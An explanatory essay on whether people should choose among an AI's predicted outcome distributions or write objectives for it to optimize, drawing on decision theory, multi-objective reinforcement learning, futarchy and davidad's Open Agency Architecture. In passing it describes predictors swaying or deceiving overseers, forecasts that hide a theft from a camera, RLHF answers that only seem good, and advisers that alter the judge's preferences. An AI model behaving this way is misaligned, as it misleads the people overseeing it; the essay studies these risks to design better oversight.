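# Choosing between predicted outcome distributions or writing an objective for an AI to optimize

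## Two ways to put human preferences into an AI's decisions

An AI system may forecast the results of an action very well, but a person's preferences still have to determine whether those results are worth having. She can supply those preferences at two points. She can wait until the AI has forecast the results of each available action, then read the forecasts and pick an action. Or she can write an objective beforehand, stating in numbers, code or prose what counts as good, and leave the AI to find whatever scores best. For example, an investor could read forecasts for three portfolios and buy one of them, or she could tell a program to maximize the average return minus a penalty for risk.

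### The four steps of a decision

In both designs, someone or something has to list the available actions, predict what each would bring, evaluate the predictions and select an action. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) build a theory of AI's economic role on a similar division. A textbook decision maker already knows the payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) of each action *x* in each possible state of the world *θ*, and picks the action with the highest average payoff given uncertainty about *θ*. Agrawal and colleagues ask how the decision maker learns *u*, and they use the word "judgment" only for that work. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be trivial. Under uncertainty, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer or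 pay a thief, and a fraud forecast, however accurate, contains neither figure.

With a menu, the AI predicts the outcomes of each action, and the person evaluates the predictions and chooses an action. Either of them may draw up the list of actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) formalizes this design with a finite set of actions and a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. For each action, a predictor (an AI system tasked with forecasting, not acting) reports the probability of every outcome if the person takes that action. Each report is a conditional prediction, and its probabilities form an outcome distribution, which decision theorists call a lottery. The person only needs to be able to rank any two lotteries without her rankings being circular. She does not have to rate how good any outcome is on a scale.

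A person who writes an objective states her standard once, in general terms, and the AI applies it to every candidate, including ones she never considered, to select one. The objective is usually expressed mathematically as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Often the AI evaluates a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation, rather than a single action. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the score of a policy *π* as *J*(*π*) = E[*G*(*τ*)], where *τ* is the course of events that the policy produces and *G* is the utility function. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the designer usually writes a reward function that scores each step of behavior,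 and *G* is the sum of those scores. Knox and colleagues point out that the quality of the measure limits how good the results can be, even if the AI optimizes it perfectly.

### One choice, made both ways

Suppose policy A brings a benefit of 50 for certain. Policy B brings 60 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 it causes a loss of size *L*. The mean of B is

0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × *L* = 59.4 − 0.01*L*,

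which exceeds 50 whenever *L* is below 940. An AI that maximizes the mean takes B if the objective puts the loss at 900 (B then averages 50.4) and takes A if the objective puts it at 1,000 (49.4). If the author forgets the loss, the objective in effect sets it to zero, and B wins easily.

So whoever writes an objective has to state *L*, and many losses have no obvious figure. Government agencies sometimes supply one. Knox and colleagues cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a price on reductions in small risks of death. If the loss is one death and each unit in the example stands for $10,000, *L* is 1,160 and the AI takes A. If the writer thought $9 million was more accurate, the AI would take B. The writer also has to decide whether one chance in a hundred still counts as a small risk.

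A person who sees both lotteries answers the same question without naming a number. If she takes A, she has treated the loss as at least as bad as 940; if she takes B, as no worse than that. This inequality settles the current choice but may not settle the next one. If the probability of the loss falls to 0.001, the threshold rises to 9,940. An AI that has been given *L* = 1,160 switches to B without further help. The person who picked A has shown only that her *L* is at least 940, so she has to compare the lotteries again.

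The arithmetic also runs backwards, as a check on an objective that somebody has already written. Knox and colleagues take a safe default and a gamble that might turn out better or worse, compute the odds at which the objective rates the two as equal, and ask whether people would accept those odds. An objective with *L* = 940 accepts one disaster in a hundred tries for a gain of 10 on each of the others. (They apply the check to reward functions for driving, where the safe default is to leave the car parked.)

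### Why an ideal person would get the same answer from both

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that the two ways of answering are equivalent under certain conditions. Their theorem assumes that a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms. The first, completeness, is that she prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. The second, transitivity, is that if she prefers lottery A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The third, continuity, is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as attractive to her as B. The fourth, independence, is that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and any third lottery to a coin toss between B and that same lottery.

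If her preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximizes the expectation of some utility function obeys the axioms. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The proof constructs the utility function, and we can illustrate this with the example above. The proof assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, the benefit of 60, and 0 to the worst, the loss. By continuity, there is some probability *q* at which she is indifferent between 50 for certain and a gamble that brings 60 with probability *q* and the loss otherwise. This *q* is the utility of 50. Policy B is such a gamble, with a winning probability of 0.99, so she prefers A exactly when her *q* is above 0.99. A *q* of 0.995 corresponds to an *L* of 1,940 on the original scale. With more outcomes,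 independence lets us replace each intermediate outcome with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and she prefers the lottery where that probability is higher.

The theorem shows only that she chooses as if she were maximizing *q*. She may not be able to write *q* down, or even know that she has one. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took these to be objective chances, while many later theorists take them to be a person's own degrees of belief. The probabilities on a menu come from the predictor, so the theorem applies to her choices only to the extent that she treats its forecasts as the real chances.

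If an ideal person, one who obeys the axioms, gets honest forecasts and writes her own utility function as the objective, an AI searching the same actions that the menu would list will pick what she would have picked, except possibly when options tie. For her, any difference between the designs has to start with a mistake. The forecasts may be wrong or slanted. She may misread a lottery, perhaps most easily in its tail, the rare and extreme outcomes, which include B's one percent. The objective may put *L* too low or leave it out. The search can make any of these mistakes worse, because a process that looks for high scores also finds options whose scores are high by error. Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favors high-scoring options, including those scored high by mistake. Most of the argument between the two designs is about how large these errors are and which design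 exposes people to more of them.

Some people violate the axioms of expected utility theory without obviously making a mistake. Somebody who always minimizes deaths first, and looks at cost only to break ties, violates continuity, because no saving, however large, makes up for the slightest extra risk of death. No utility function reproduces her ranking, though a written two-stage rule could. She can still use a menu, since Hudson's main result requires only complete and transitive preferences. Hudson adds independence only for a variant in which the person averages the forecasts of several predictors. Independence is the axiom that experimental subjects most famously violate, in the choices known as the Allais paradox. As Stefánsson recounts in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, expected utility theory has drawn both conceptual and empirical criticism, so it is not settled that every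 violation is an error. A person using a menu can still make a choice that violates the axioms, whereas an AI that maximizes expected utility would override it.

### Preferences before the search or after it

Engineers face the same choice in multi-objective optimization, which deals with problems whose aims conflict, such as cost and safety. The most widely used classification sorts methods by when the decision maker states her preferences. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025), a paper on runway scheduling, traces it to Hwang and Masud in 1979, with later changes by Miettinen in 1999. In an a priori method, such as writing an objective for an AI, she states her preferences before the search, and the method combines all the aims into a single score, typically by giving each aim a weight. In an a posteriori method, such as choosing from a menu of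 predicted outcome distributions, the search comes first. It returns a set of Pareto-optimal options, which can't be improved on one aim without getting worse on another, and she chooses from the set.

According to *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014), a priori methods work well if the usual rationality axioms hold and someone can formulate the decision maker's utility function accurately. Much of the field doubts the second condition. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) imagine a planner who could make a transport system more efficient with a new train line that blocks a beautiful view. The planner could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices. But they argue that setting weights requires judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder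 than choosing among actual alternatives, and harder still when the planner is a committee whose members disagree. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) add in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* that a single score produces a single solution, so the decision maker never learns what the alternatives were. If she changes her mind, someone has to adjust the score and run the learning again.

Timing also affects how much thinking people have to do. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, judgment takes time, and a person who hears the prediction first can spend all of that time on the situation that will arise. This saves the most thinking when the prediction is perfect, as the basic model assumes. But in a menu of lotteries, each action still has several possible outcomes, and the person choosing has to weigh them all.

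A posteriori methods have their own drawback, which is that the list of options can be long. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision support, cites psychological research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they choose. That favors asking late, but the survey also warns that the number and complexity of the options can overwhelm people. The software therefore has to shorten the list, and a careless filter can remove the option the person wanted. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. The first treatment has an even chance of giving full effect with no comfort or full comfort with no effect. The second gives 0.45 on both for certain. The first averages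 0.5 on each aim, so a filter that compares averages discards the second. Yet both possible results of the first treatment have a utility of zero, while the second has a utility of 0.2025. Averages might suit someone who repeats the same policy many times, but a patient will most likely go through the treatment once. Röpke and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions before they drop any option, which leaves a longer list.

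Interactive methods fall between the two. The software shows the person a few options, she reacts, and the search moves toward what she seems to want. She doesn't have to go through a long list of options, but *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that these methods assume she can give stable answers in whatever form the method requires.

In a third design, people judge only the outcome that occurs, without writing an objective or choosing among forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyze a version in which an expert recommends an action. The decision maker follows the recommendation, sees the outcome, and then pays the expert in proportion to the utility she got.

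## The case for choosing among predicted distributions

In 2023 Rubi Hudson, discussing a proposal written with Johannes Treutlein, argued that it is much safer for people to choose an action when they can see its predicted outcome distribution than to specify a utility function and let it choose for them. If the function leaves something out, an AI searching for the highest score may sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher score. Hudson said that people comparing forecasts aren't pushing in any particular direction, so choosing this way doesn't make them likely to overlook bad outcomes.

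In the earlier example, the AI took policy B if the person who wrote its objective forgot about the rare loss. Someone choosing between predicted distributions may not have thought of the loss either, but an honest forecast for B includes it, so she can consider it before she chooses.

Hudson added that anyone who could write down the right utility function could skip the predictor and train an AI to maximize that function. Training a predictor does not require one. Under the scoring rules Hudson later studied, a forecast that gave the actual outcome a 90 percent probability earns the same score whether that outcome was a success or a disaster. A person choosing among predicted distributions also decides before any of the outcomes has affected her. Hudson notes that if she instead judges results afterwards, the outcome may have changed what she wants or left her unable to report honestly.

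All this assumes that the forecasts describe what matters. Somebody has to decide what counts as an outcome, and a list that covers only profits hides injuries as thoroughly as a careless objective does. Hudson also attached a condition, which is that people can get at what the predictor knows. (Caspar Oesterheld, replying, doubted that people judge whole distributions as well as they judge single outcomes.)

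### Where the idea comes from

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why that condition matters with a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera, the forecast image may look the same as if the diamond were still there. The forecast doesn't reveal the theft, though the predictor's internal model may represent it. Similarly, someone who always chooses the action whose forecast shows the largest number of happy people could end up with people who only look happy on camera.

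Christiano and colleagues call accessing the internal model "eliciting latent knowledge". Hubinger and colleagues, who include Hudson and Treutlein, agree that planning directly on forecasts would probably require solving this problem to some degree. They mostly look for uses of a predictor that don't require solving it, such as predicting what a researcher will have produced after a year on a project. Their paper therefore supports only part of the case for choosing among predicted distributions. They argue that prediction is a simple goal, and that training is therefore more likely to produce a system that really pursues it than one that pursues a more complicated goal.

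Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this would be hard to control. One difficulty is that an answer can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast of inflation, for example, changes what consumers buy, and that changes inflation. As a remedy, Hudson proposes conditional predictions, in which the predictor makes a separate forecast for each response a person might make. Each forecast takes her response as given, so it can't alter the outcome by altering that response. The forecasts can still sway which response she picks, and Hudson tries to remove predictors' incentive to sway her by making them compete on accuracy.

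Reinforcement learning researchers proposed a similar design in a debate about rewards. Silver and colleagues had claimed that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an AI should keep a separate score for each aim, learn many policies, and let an overseer select among them. They don't expect people to specify rewards correctly, "especially not in one go". For example, the engineers of a self-driving car are probably not ethicists or legal experts, and they may not be responsible for its use. Vamplew and colleagues want whoever is responsible to see the available trade-offs. They concede that a superintelligent AI might still deceive its overseers.

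### Good options that no weighted sum selects

A menu of predicted distributions can include options that the usual kind of written objective, a weighted sum, never picks. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that we can reduce to three actions. Suppose the two aims are speed and safety, and the objective weights speed by *w* and safety by 1 − *w*.

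| Action | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | *w* | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.35*w* | 0.35 |

Z is Pareto-optimal, since X is less safe and Y is slower. Z beats X on the weighted sum only if *w* is below 0.46, and beats Y only if *w* is above 0.57, so no weight would make an AI that maximizes the sum choose Z. But somebody who wants the fastest option with a safety score of at least 0.3 would pick Z from a menu. This matters in practice because weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine aims in problems of this kind, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

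One way around this without a menu is to randomize. An AI that takes X with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.7 averages 0.65 on speed and 0.35 on safety, which beats Z. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomize. But this mixture has a 30 percent chance of no safety at all. Reymond and colleagues give the example of a hydroelectric plant manager who does not want a policy that might completely drain the reservoir, even if that policy is optimal on average.

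The other way is to write a better formula. The last column of the table shows each action's shortfall from the best available score, on the aim where that shortfall is larger. An AI that minimizes this number takes Z. With adjustable weights on the shortfalls, the formula is called Tchebycheff scalarization, and *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) notes that it can find every Pareto-optimal policy. So the menu has an advantage here over weighted sums but not over written objectives in general, though a person with a menu doesn't need to know which formula would lead to Z.

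### Preferences about the distribution itself

Some people care about features of a distribution that no expected utility captures, such as a limit on the chance of disaster. For example, a regulator might reject any option with more than a 0.5 percent chance of losing 500, then choose the highest average among the rest. Option C gains 60 with probability 0.994 and loses 500 with probability 0.006. It averages 56.64, but the regulator rejects it in favor of a certain 50. A coin toss between C and the certain 50 has a 0.3 percent chance of the loss and averages 53.32, so she prefers the toss to the certain 50. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that anyone who prefers the certain 50 to C should also prefer it to the toss.

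Someone who doesn't maximize expected utility can still choose from a menu of predicted distributions, as can someone who always minimizes deaths first. Oesterheld granted this point to Hudson. With two competing predictors, the person can rank distributions by any rule that gives each one a number and still get her favorite. Paying an expert in proportion to the resulting utility works only if she wants to maximize expected utility. Oesterheld did not think the difference very important, because maximizing expected utility seemed much more plausible than the alternatives. The two-predictor scheme might also fail for someone whose preferences run in circles or depend on what else is on the menu.

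The value of this advantage depends on whether the regulator's rule is reasonable and whether she knows it beforehand. She can write a limit she already knows into an objective as a constraint, but she needs the menu if she discovers that 0.6 percent is too much only when she sees C.

### Changing one's mind

A person who can choose from the full range of predicted outcomes can easily change her mind. Reymond and colleagues built a single neural network that covers many trade-offs. The user enters the total she wants for each aim and the number of steps in which to reach it, and the network picks actions accordingly. It learns from its own past attempts. If an attempt ended with a certain amount of electricity and flooding, training treats each action in it as the right one for a user who wants that result. A user who later prefers less flooding can enter a different target without retraining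 the network.

Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar cycle of review and adjustment. The AI learns a set of policies, and an overseer selects one and then reviews the results. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can simply select another policy. If the estimates were wrong, the AI needs more training. If the review reveals an aim that nobody had included, engineers have to change the system itself. The overseer can therefore change priorities easily only among aims that the system has measured from the start. The separate scores also help explain a bad result, because the overseer can see which trade-off the AI made and what the alternatives would have brought, whereas an AI with a single score can report little more than that its action maximized the score.

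Revising a written objective can take less time than this contrast suggests. An algorithm by Qiu and colleagues explores its environment once, before anyone has stated a preference, and can then compute a policy for any number of different weights. The user still has to think of the new weights, but she doesn't have to wait for the AI to explore again.

### Deciding which distributions reach the menu

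All these advantages depend on a list short enough for a person to read. Röpke and colleagues shorten it by removing distributions that others dominate. In their medical example, each treatment has some probability of doing no better, on both aims at once, than a given level of effectiveness and a given level of comfort. One treatment dominates another if it meets two conditions. First, this probability is never higher for it than for the other, whatever the two levels are. Second, on at least one aim taken alone, its probability of doing no better than a given level is never higher than the other's and is lower for some levels. A further filter removes any treatment that a random mixture of the others dominates.

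For problems with two aims, they prove that this removes nothing needed by people who want more of each aim and avoid lotteries that contain the worst possible outcome. Such people never prefer a coin toss between full effect with full comfort and neither over a coin toss between full effect without comfort and full comfort without effect. Mathematically, their utility function *u* satisfies ∂²*u*/∂*v*₁∂*v*₂ ≤ 0, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the scores on the two aims.

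But the patient in their own example is outside this class. His utility is the product *v*₁*v*₂, for which the derivative is 1. The filter keeps both of his original treatments, the even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the certain (0.45, 0.45). If a third treatment offers an even chance of (0.9, 0.9) or (0, 0), the filter deletes it because the first treatment dominates it. Yet the third treatment is his favorite, with an expected utility of 0.405, twice that of the better original treatment. Although the filter compares whole distributions, it relies on an assumption about what people want, which somebody had to write down before the patient saw any options.

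The lists also remain long. Röpke and colleagues tested their filters on randomly generated problems with two aims. In the largest problems, which had only 15 states, four actions and seven steps, the first filter left an average of 639 distributions. The mixture filter kept 53 percent of those. Comparing averages alone would have left 3.4 percent, and keeping only those that some weighted sum selects would have left 1.3 percent. In the smallest problems, with five states and two actions, the first filter left 13 distributions.

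### Searching by comparing groups of actions

A person can find her favorite action without reading a forecast for every one. In the method Hudson describes, she splits the actions into two halves and asks what will happen if she takes an action from the first half, and what will happen if she takes one from the second. She keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats this until one action is left, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

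The forecast for a group has a definite meaning because the predictors can work backwards from the last comparison, which is between two single actions. She will take the one she prefers, so one step earlier, the forecast for the pair is the forecast for that action. By the same reasoning, the forecast for half a million actions is the forecast for the one she likes most. She will end up with her favorite action, provided that the predictors are honest and foresee her choices correctly.

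Hudson illustrates the need for such a search with a professor going out to lunch. If the professor asks only about restaurants, the predictor can still influence which dish he orders, for instance by forecasting that he won't enjoy the meal, which makes him choose something cheap. Defining actions in more detail leaves less room for this influence but creates far more actions to compare. The professor can instead compare cuisines, then restaurants, then dishes. Alternatively, the predictor can first forecast which action a person will end up choosing. A single comparison between that action and all the others, taken as one group, can then be enough to make the decision.

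The search reduces how much the person has to read, but it makes Hudson's opening claim somewhat harder to defend. Twenty comparisons lead to the same action as reading a million forecasts and choosing the most attractive one. That process pushes toward whatever looks best to the person, and some forecasts may look best because she misreads them.

### A planner for epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed a menu of policies for policymakers weighing infections against economic losses. They considered it difficult, and sometimes unrealistic, to fix the weight between the two in advance. Their method first estimates how fast the disease spreads under three levels of restrictions. It then finds the best policy for each of several weights and simulates each policy many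 times. For each policy, the policymaker sees the restrictions it would impose now and the average course of infections and economic costs, with prediction bands that contain most of the simulated results.

A demonstration for Beijing on February 10, 2020 showed one policy that resembled suppression of the disease, one that resembled mitigation, and one that was close to periodic lockdowns. To check the forecasts, Wan and colleagues fitted the model to data from six Chinese cities up to the twelfth day and predicted confirmed cases through the 120th, given the restrictions the cities actually imposed. The 99 percent bands usually covered the observed counts.

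The display's 99 percent bands omit the most extreme half percent at each end of a distribution, where a rare disaster would be. Infections and economic costs have separate bands, so a policymaker can't tell whether the worst epidemics would also be the most expensive. The planner can also miss options like Z in the table above, because it builds its menu from a set of weights and excludes randomized policies.

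In simulations, the planner's policies generally did better than rules based on expert practice, such as tightening restrictions when daily cases pass a threshold. Wan and colleagues fixed the weights before the tests, so the results measure the quality of the options, not how well policymakers would choose among them. They say that choice is arguably beyond the scope of data-driven methods, and suggest that a committee or the citizens could discuss the options or vote on them.

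## The case for writing an objective, and for judging results afterwards

Instead of choosing between predicted outcome distributions, a person can write an objective and leave an AI to apply it, or act on an AI's advice and judge only the outcome that occurs. Different people defend these two alternatives. Caspar Oesterheld argued for the second against Hudson. Oesterheld was comparing how well people judge distributions with how well they judge outcomes, not defending an explicit utility function.

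### Deciding once, in advance

People can spend weeks writing an objective, show it to colleagues and revise it before any decision depends on it. Others can test it on cases they already understand, as Knox and colleagues did with reward functions for driving. The same standard then applies to every decision. A bank with millions of card payments a day can't ask someone to choose between two predicted outcome distributions for each one, but it can decide once how many honest customers it would turn away to stop one thief.

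Someone writing a utility function also rates single outcomes, rather than comparing whole distributions as she would with a menu, and the AI weights her ratings by the outcomes' probabilities. For policy B in the earlier example, she has to say how bad the loss is, but she doesn't need a feel for how one chance in a hundred differs from one in a thousand.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that people are reasonably good at defining rational axioms but rather bad at acting on them. Its main example is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People tend to accept this principle, yet in many experiments their choices violate it, especially when the situation keeps changing and there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues attribute these violations to limited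 comprehension, so they think an AI that imitated such choices would copy people's confusion instead of serving their interests. They want designers to align AI with axioms stated beforehand.

One method they recommend uses software that asks a person to compare options in pairs and, after each answer, fills in whatever follows by transitivity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, the software infers that she prefers A to C without asking, so her final ranking can't be circular. But if she would have picked C over A, her ranking depends on the order of the questions. If the software had asked about B and C and then about C and A, it would have inferred that she prefers B to A.

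Transitivity is also an easy case. It restricts how options can be ranked but doesn't determine how bad the loss in policy B is. Someone can be very good at recognizing sound axioms and still have no idea what *L* should be.

The paper's experimental evidence also relates only indirectly to the question. The experiments compare two methods of choosing words from GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One method scored higher on a formula that measures resemblance to human writing, and the other scored higher on a formula that measures coherence and variety. Human readers mostly preferred the second method, with 66 percent finding its texts more coherent and about 60 percent finding them more fluent. An invented standard did better than one copied from human behavior, but the researchers could tell only because readers judged the finished texts.

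A rule agreed beforehand may help a committee more than it helps one person. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few weak conditions. A common response is to keep every option unless all members rank the same other option above it. Rodemann and colleagues object that this can discard information about how strongly each member feels, which a rule written in advance could use.

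### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed governing a country by a written objective, a system Hanson named futarchy. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A policy becomes law when the market clearly expects it to increase welfare.

The forecasts come from conditional bets. Speculators trade an asset that pays in proportion to measured welfare at a later date. In one market the trades count only if a policy becomes law, and in another only if it doesn't. When the condition fails, everyone in that market gets their money back, so Hanson calls these "called-off bets" in *Futarchy*. If the asset trades at $52 in the first market and $50 in the second, speculators expect the policy to raise measured welfare by 4 percent.

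Hanson's argument rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail mainly because they don't gather available information, that speculative markets gather it better than any other institution, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. For the second, Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets on US presidential elections were closer to the result than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. Nobody was using these markets to decide the events they forecast.

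Representatives could build the measure gradually, starting from GDP. They could compare each proposed change with the current formula on real or hypothetical choices, and keep whichever version's mistakes are more tolerable. They could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment this way. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* also considers a more radical measure, the total market value of the nation's real estate and its citizenships, which would be made tradeable.

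Voters under futarchy don't have to read a distribution, because a market price averages over it. A small chance of disaster shows up only as a slightly lower price, and only if the measure counts the disaster. Hanson also noted that measured welfare doesn't fall when a country risks a catastrophe but happens to avoid it, so the measure might have to include estimates of those risks. He conceded that speculators would approve policies that raise measured welfare without raising real welfare.

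### Planning against a model of the world

The Open Agency Architecture, a plan by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, combines a written objective with an explicit model of how the world works. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* describes a version in which AI systems draft the model and people check it. Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people state what they want in the model's formal language. Some elicitors look for courses of events that satisfy the current statement but that people would hate, which shows people what they have left out. Reinforcement learning then finds policies that do well under various weightings of the stated wishes, and another program computes a compromise among the people affected. Their representatives read a report on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to go ahead, so the plan still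 ends with people choosing between predicted outcomes, though only two.

Because nobody will have one correct model of the world, the plan uses a set *M* of models. A policy *π* passes only if

min over *P* in *M* of *P*(the requirements hold | *π*) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest acceptable chance of failure. If a policy looks safe in 99 models and dangerous in one, it fails.

Davidad objected to having people judge the plans informally because their judgment is buggy and inconsistent, even between situations that should be equivalent. A formal objective only has to limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, not capture everything people value. Laws have done something similar by drawing clear lines around certain harms. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, give the example of protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels,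 which requires no understanding of music.

One objection is that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Davidad hopes that good statements will turn out to be compact, and that people can review them as programmers review code. Kolly and Segerie argue that building the model of the world would be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history, and that the plan has many parts that all have to work. They also argue that somebody would have to decide whose wishes count and how to weight them, which is a political question that can't be settled by the bargaining program.

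The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, took up these ideas in its Safeguarded AI program, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The program originally aimed to show that AI could run important systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that can verify its safety. Its aim has since narrowed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that it no longer seemed worth paying teams to train specialized ones. In April, ARIA (2026) announced that davidad had handed the program to Nora Ammann. Ammann's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely,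 and cybersecurity is the first application.

Software is a good place to start because it is much easier to specify that a program never leaks a password than that a policy leaves people no worse off. Ammann argues for the approach mostly on grounds of speed and scale. AI agents can already write more software in an hour than teams used to write in months, and people can't review it all by hand. If machines check the proofs, a small team can focus on the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

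Those specifications still contain judgments about risk. One example in the thesis is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to decide whether to set the limit at one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, which is a choice between lotteries. A written limit lets people make that choice once, with time to deliberate. Ammann lists how to make the choice legitimately among the program's open problems.

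### Objectives in prose

Designers of language models also write objectives in prose. A rubric, for instance, lists what a good answer should contain, and a person or another model grades answers against it. In Constitutional AI, one of the methods Rodemann and colleagues favor, a model judges answers by written principles, and training uses those judgments as feedback. The AI company Anthropic has a constitution that sets out how its model Claude should act and why.

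Anyone can read such a document, and it can cover matters that nobody has a formula for. But it leaves the numbers implicit. For example, an instruction to avoid serious harm unless the benefits clearly outweigh it doesn't specify *L*, so the AI in effect supplies one whenever it applies the instruction. The author can't calculate beforehand which policy the AI will pick, and she has to find out whether the trained AI interprets the document as she intended in situations that the document doesn't mention.

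### Oesterheld's case for judging outcomes

Oesterheld expected people to judge single outcomes much better than distributions, and therefore objected to menus. A realistic outcome distribution is too large for anyone to read in full, so somebody has to compress it first. Even if an outcome consists of the answers to just 20 yes-or-no questions, the distribution covers 1,048,576 possible outcomes, each with its own probability, whereas the outcome that occurs is a single list of 20 answers. People are also systematically irrational about risk, which a predictor could exploit.

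The worry extends a familiar one about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. The model can get a high rating with an answer that only seems good. When people choose from a menu of forecasts, the predictor could similarly gain by finding actions whose distributions look good in the format people see.

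Oesterheld's alternative is to reward the adviser afterwards, in proportion to *u*(*o*), the utility that the person assigns to the actual outcome *o*. The adviser's expected pay is then proportional to the expected utility of the recommended action, so the most profitable action to recommend is the one that is best for the person. The person doesn't need to specify a utility function in advance, weigh probabilities, or judge whether the advice was wise. Reckless advice sometimes earns the adviser a lot, but on average it earns less than the best advice would.

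However, she needs a consistent scale. If she gives 50 for policy A and 60 for the good outcome of policy B, the adviser should recommend B unless it expects her to deduct more than 940 for the loss. So she still has to put a number on *L*, but only if the loss occurs, and after seeing the damage. Someone using Hudson's menu, by contrast, only has to rank the two lotteries.

Rare losses cause another problem if the adviser learns by trial and error. There is a 37 percent chance that a hundred trials of B will include no loss. If the probability of the loss is one in a thousand, that chance rises to 90 percent. An adviser that has learned only from results could easily conclude that B is better.

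### One adviser and one forecaster

Paying for results produces good advice but doesn't tell the person what to expect, so Oesterheld suggested dividing the work between two predictors. An adviser recommends an action, and a forecaster then predicts the distribution of outcomes if the person follows that recommendation. She follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the adviser in proportion to her utility and the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting earns the best expected score.

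Suppose the adviser recommends B. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it honestly reports a 1 percent chance of the loss, its expected score is

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.056.

If it reports 0.1 percent to make B look safer, its expected score drops to about −0.070. It gains nothing from a more attractive forecast because the adviser has already chosen the action.

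Oesterheld noted that this arrangement keeps both predictors honest even if they know different things, whereas Hudson's result for two competing predictors assumed that they have the same information. Hudson replied that with competing predictors, nobody has to specify the person's utility to reward them. Oesterheld wasn't convinced that this was much of an advantage, because the person only has to assess one outcome, while Hudson's method has her compare many distributions.

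Under this arrangement, the decision maker can't compare forecasts for different actions. She sees only one, for an action somebody else has chosen, and the guarantee of honesty depends on her taking that action. If she can refuse after reading the forecast, the forecaster can influence the decision again, and a scoring rule that is proper when the action is fixed may no longer make honesty the forecaster's best strategy.

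### Outcomes that change the judge

Hudson makes the main objection to judging results afterwards, which is that the outcome may change what the judge wants or prevent her from reporting honestly. An adviser rewarded according to her rating gets the same reward for a high rating whether it helped her or changed her. For example, if it recommends a drug that leaves her placid, she may gratefully give a high rating to a treatment she would have refused. Rodemann and colleagues similarly criticize RLHF for assuming that people's preferences stay fixed, even though a model's earlier answers can shift their later judgments.

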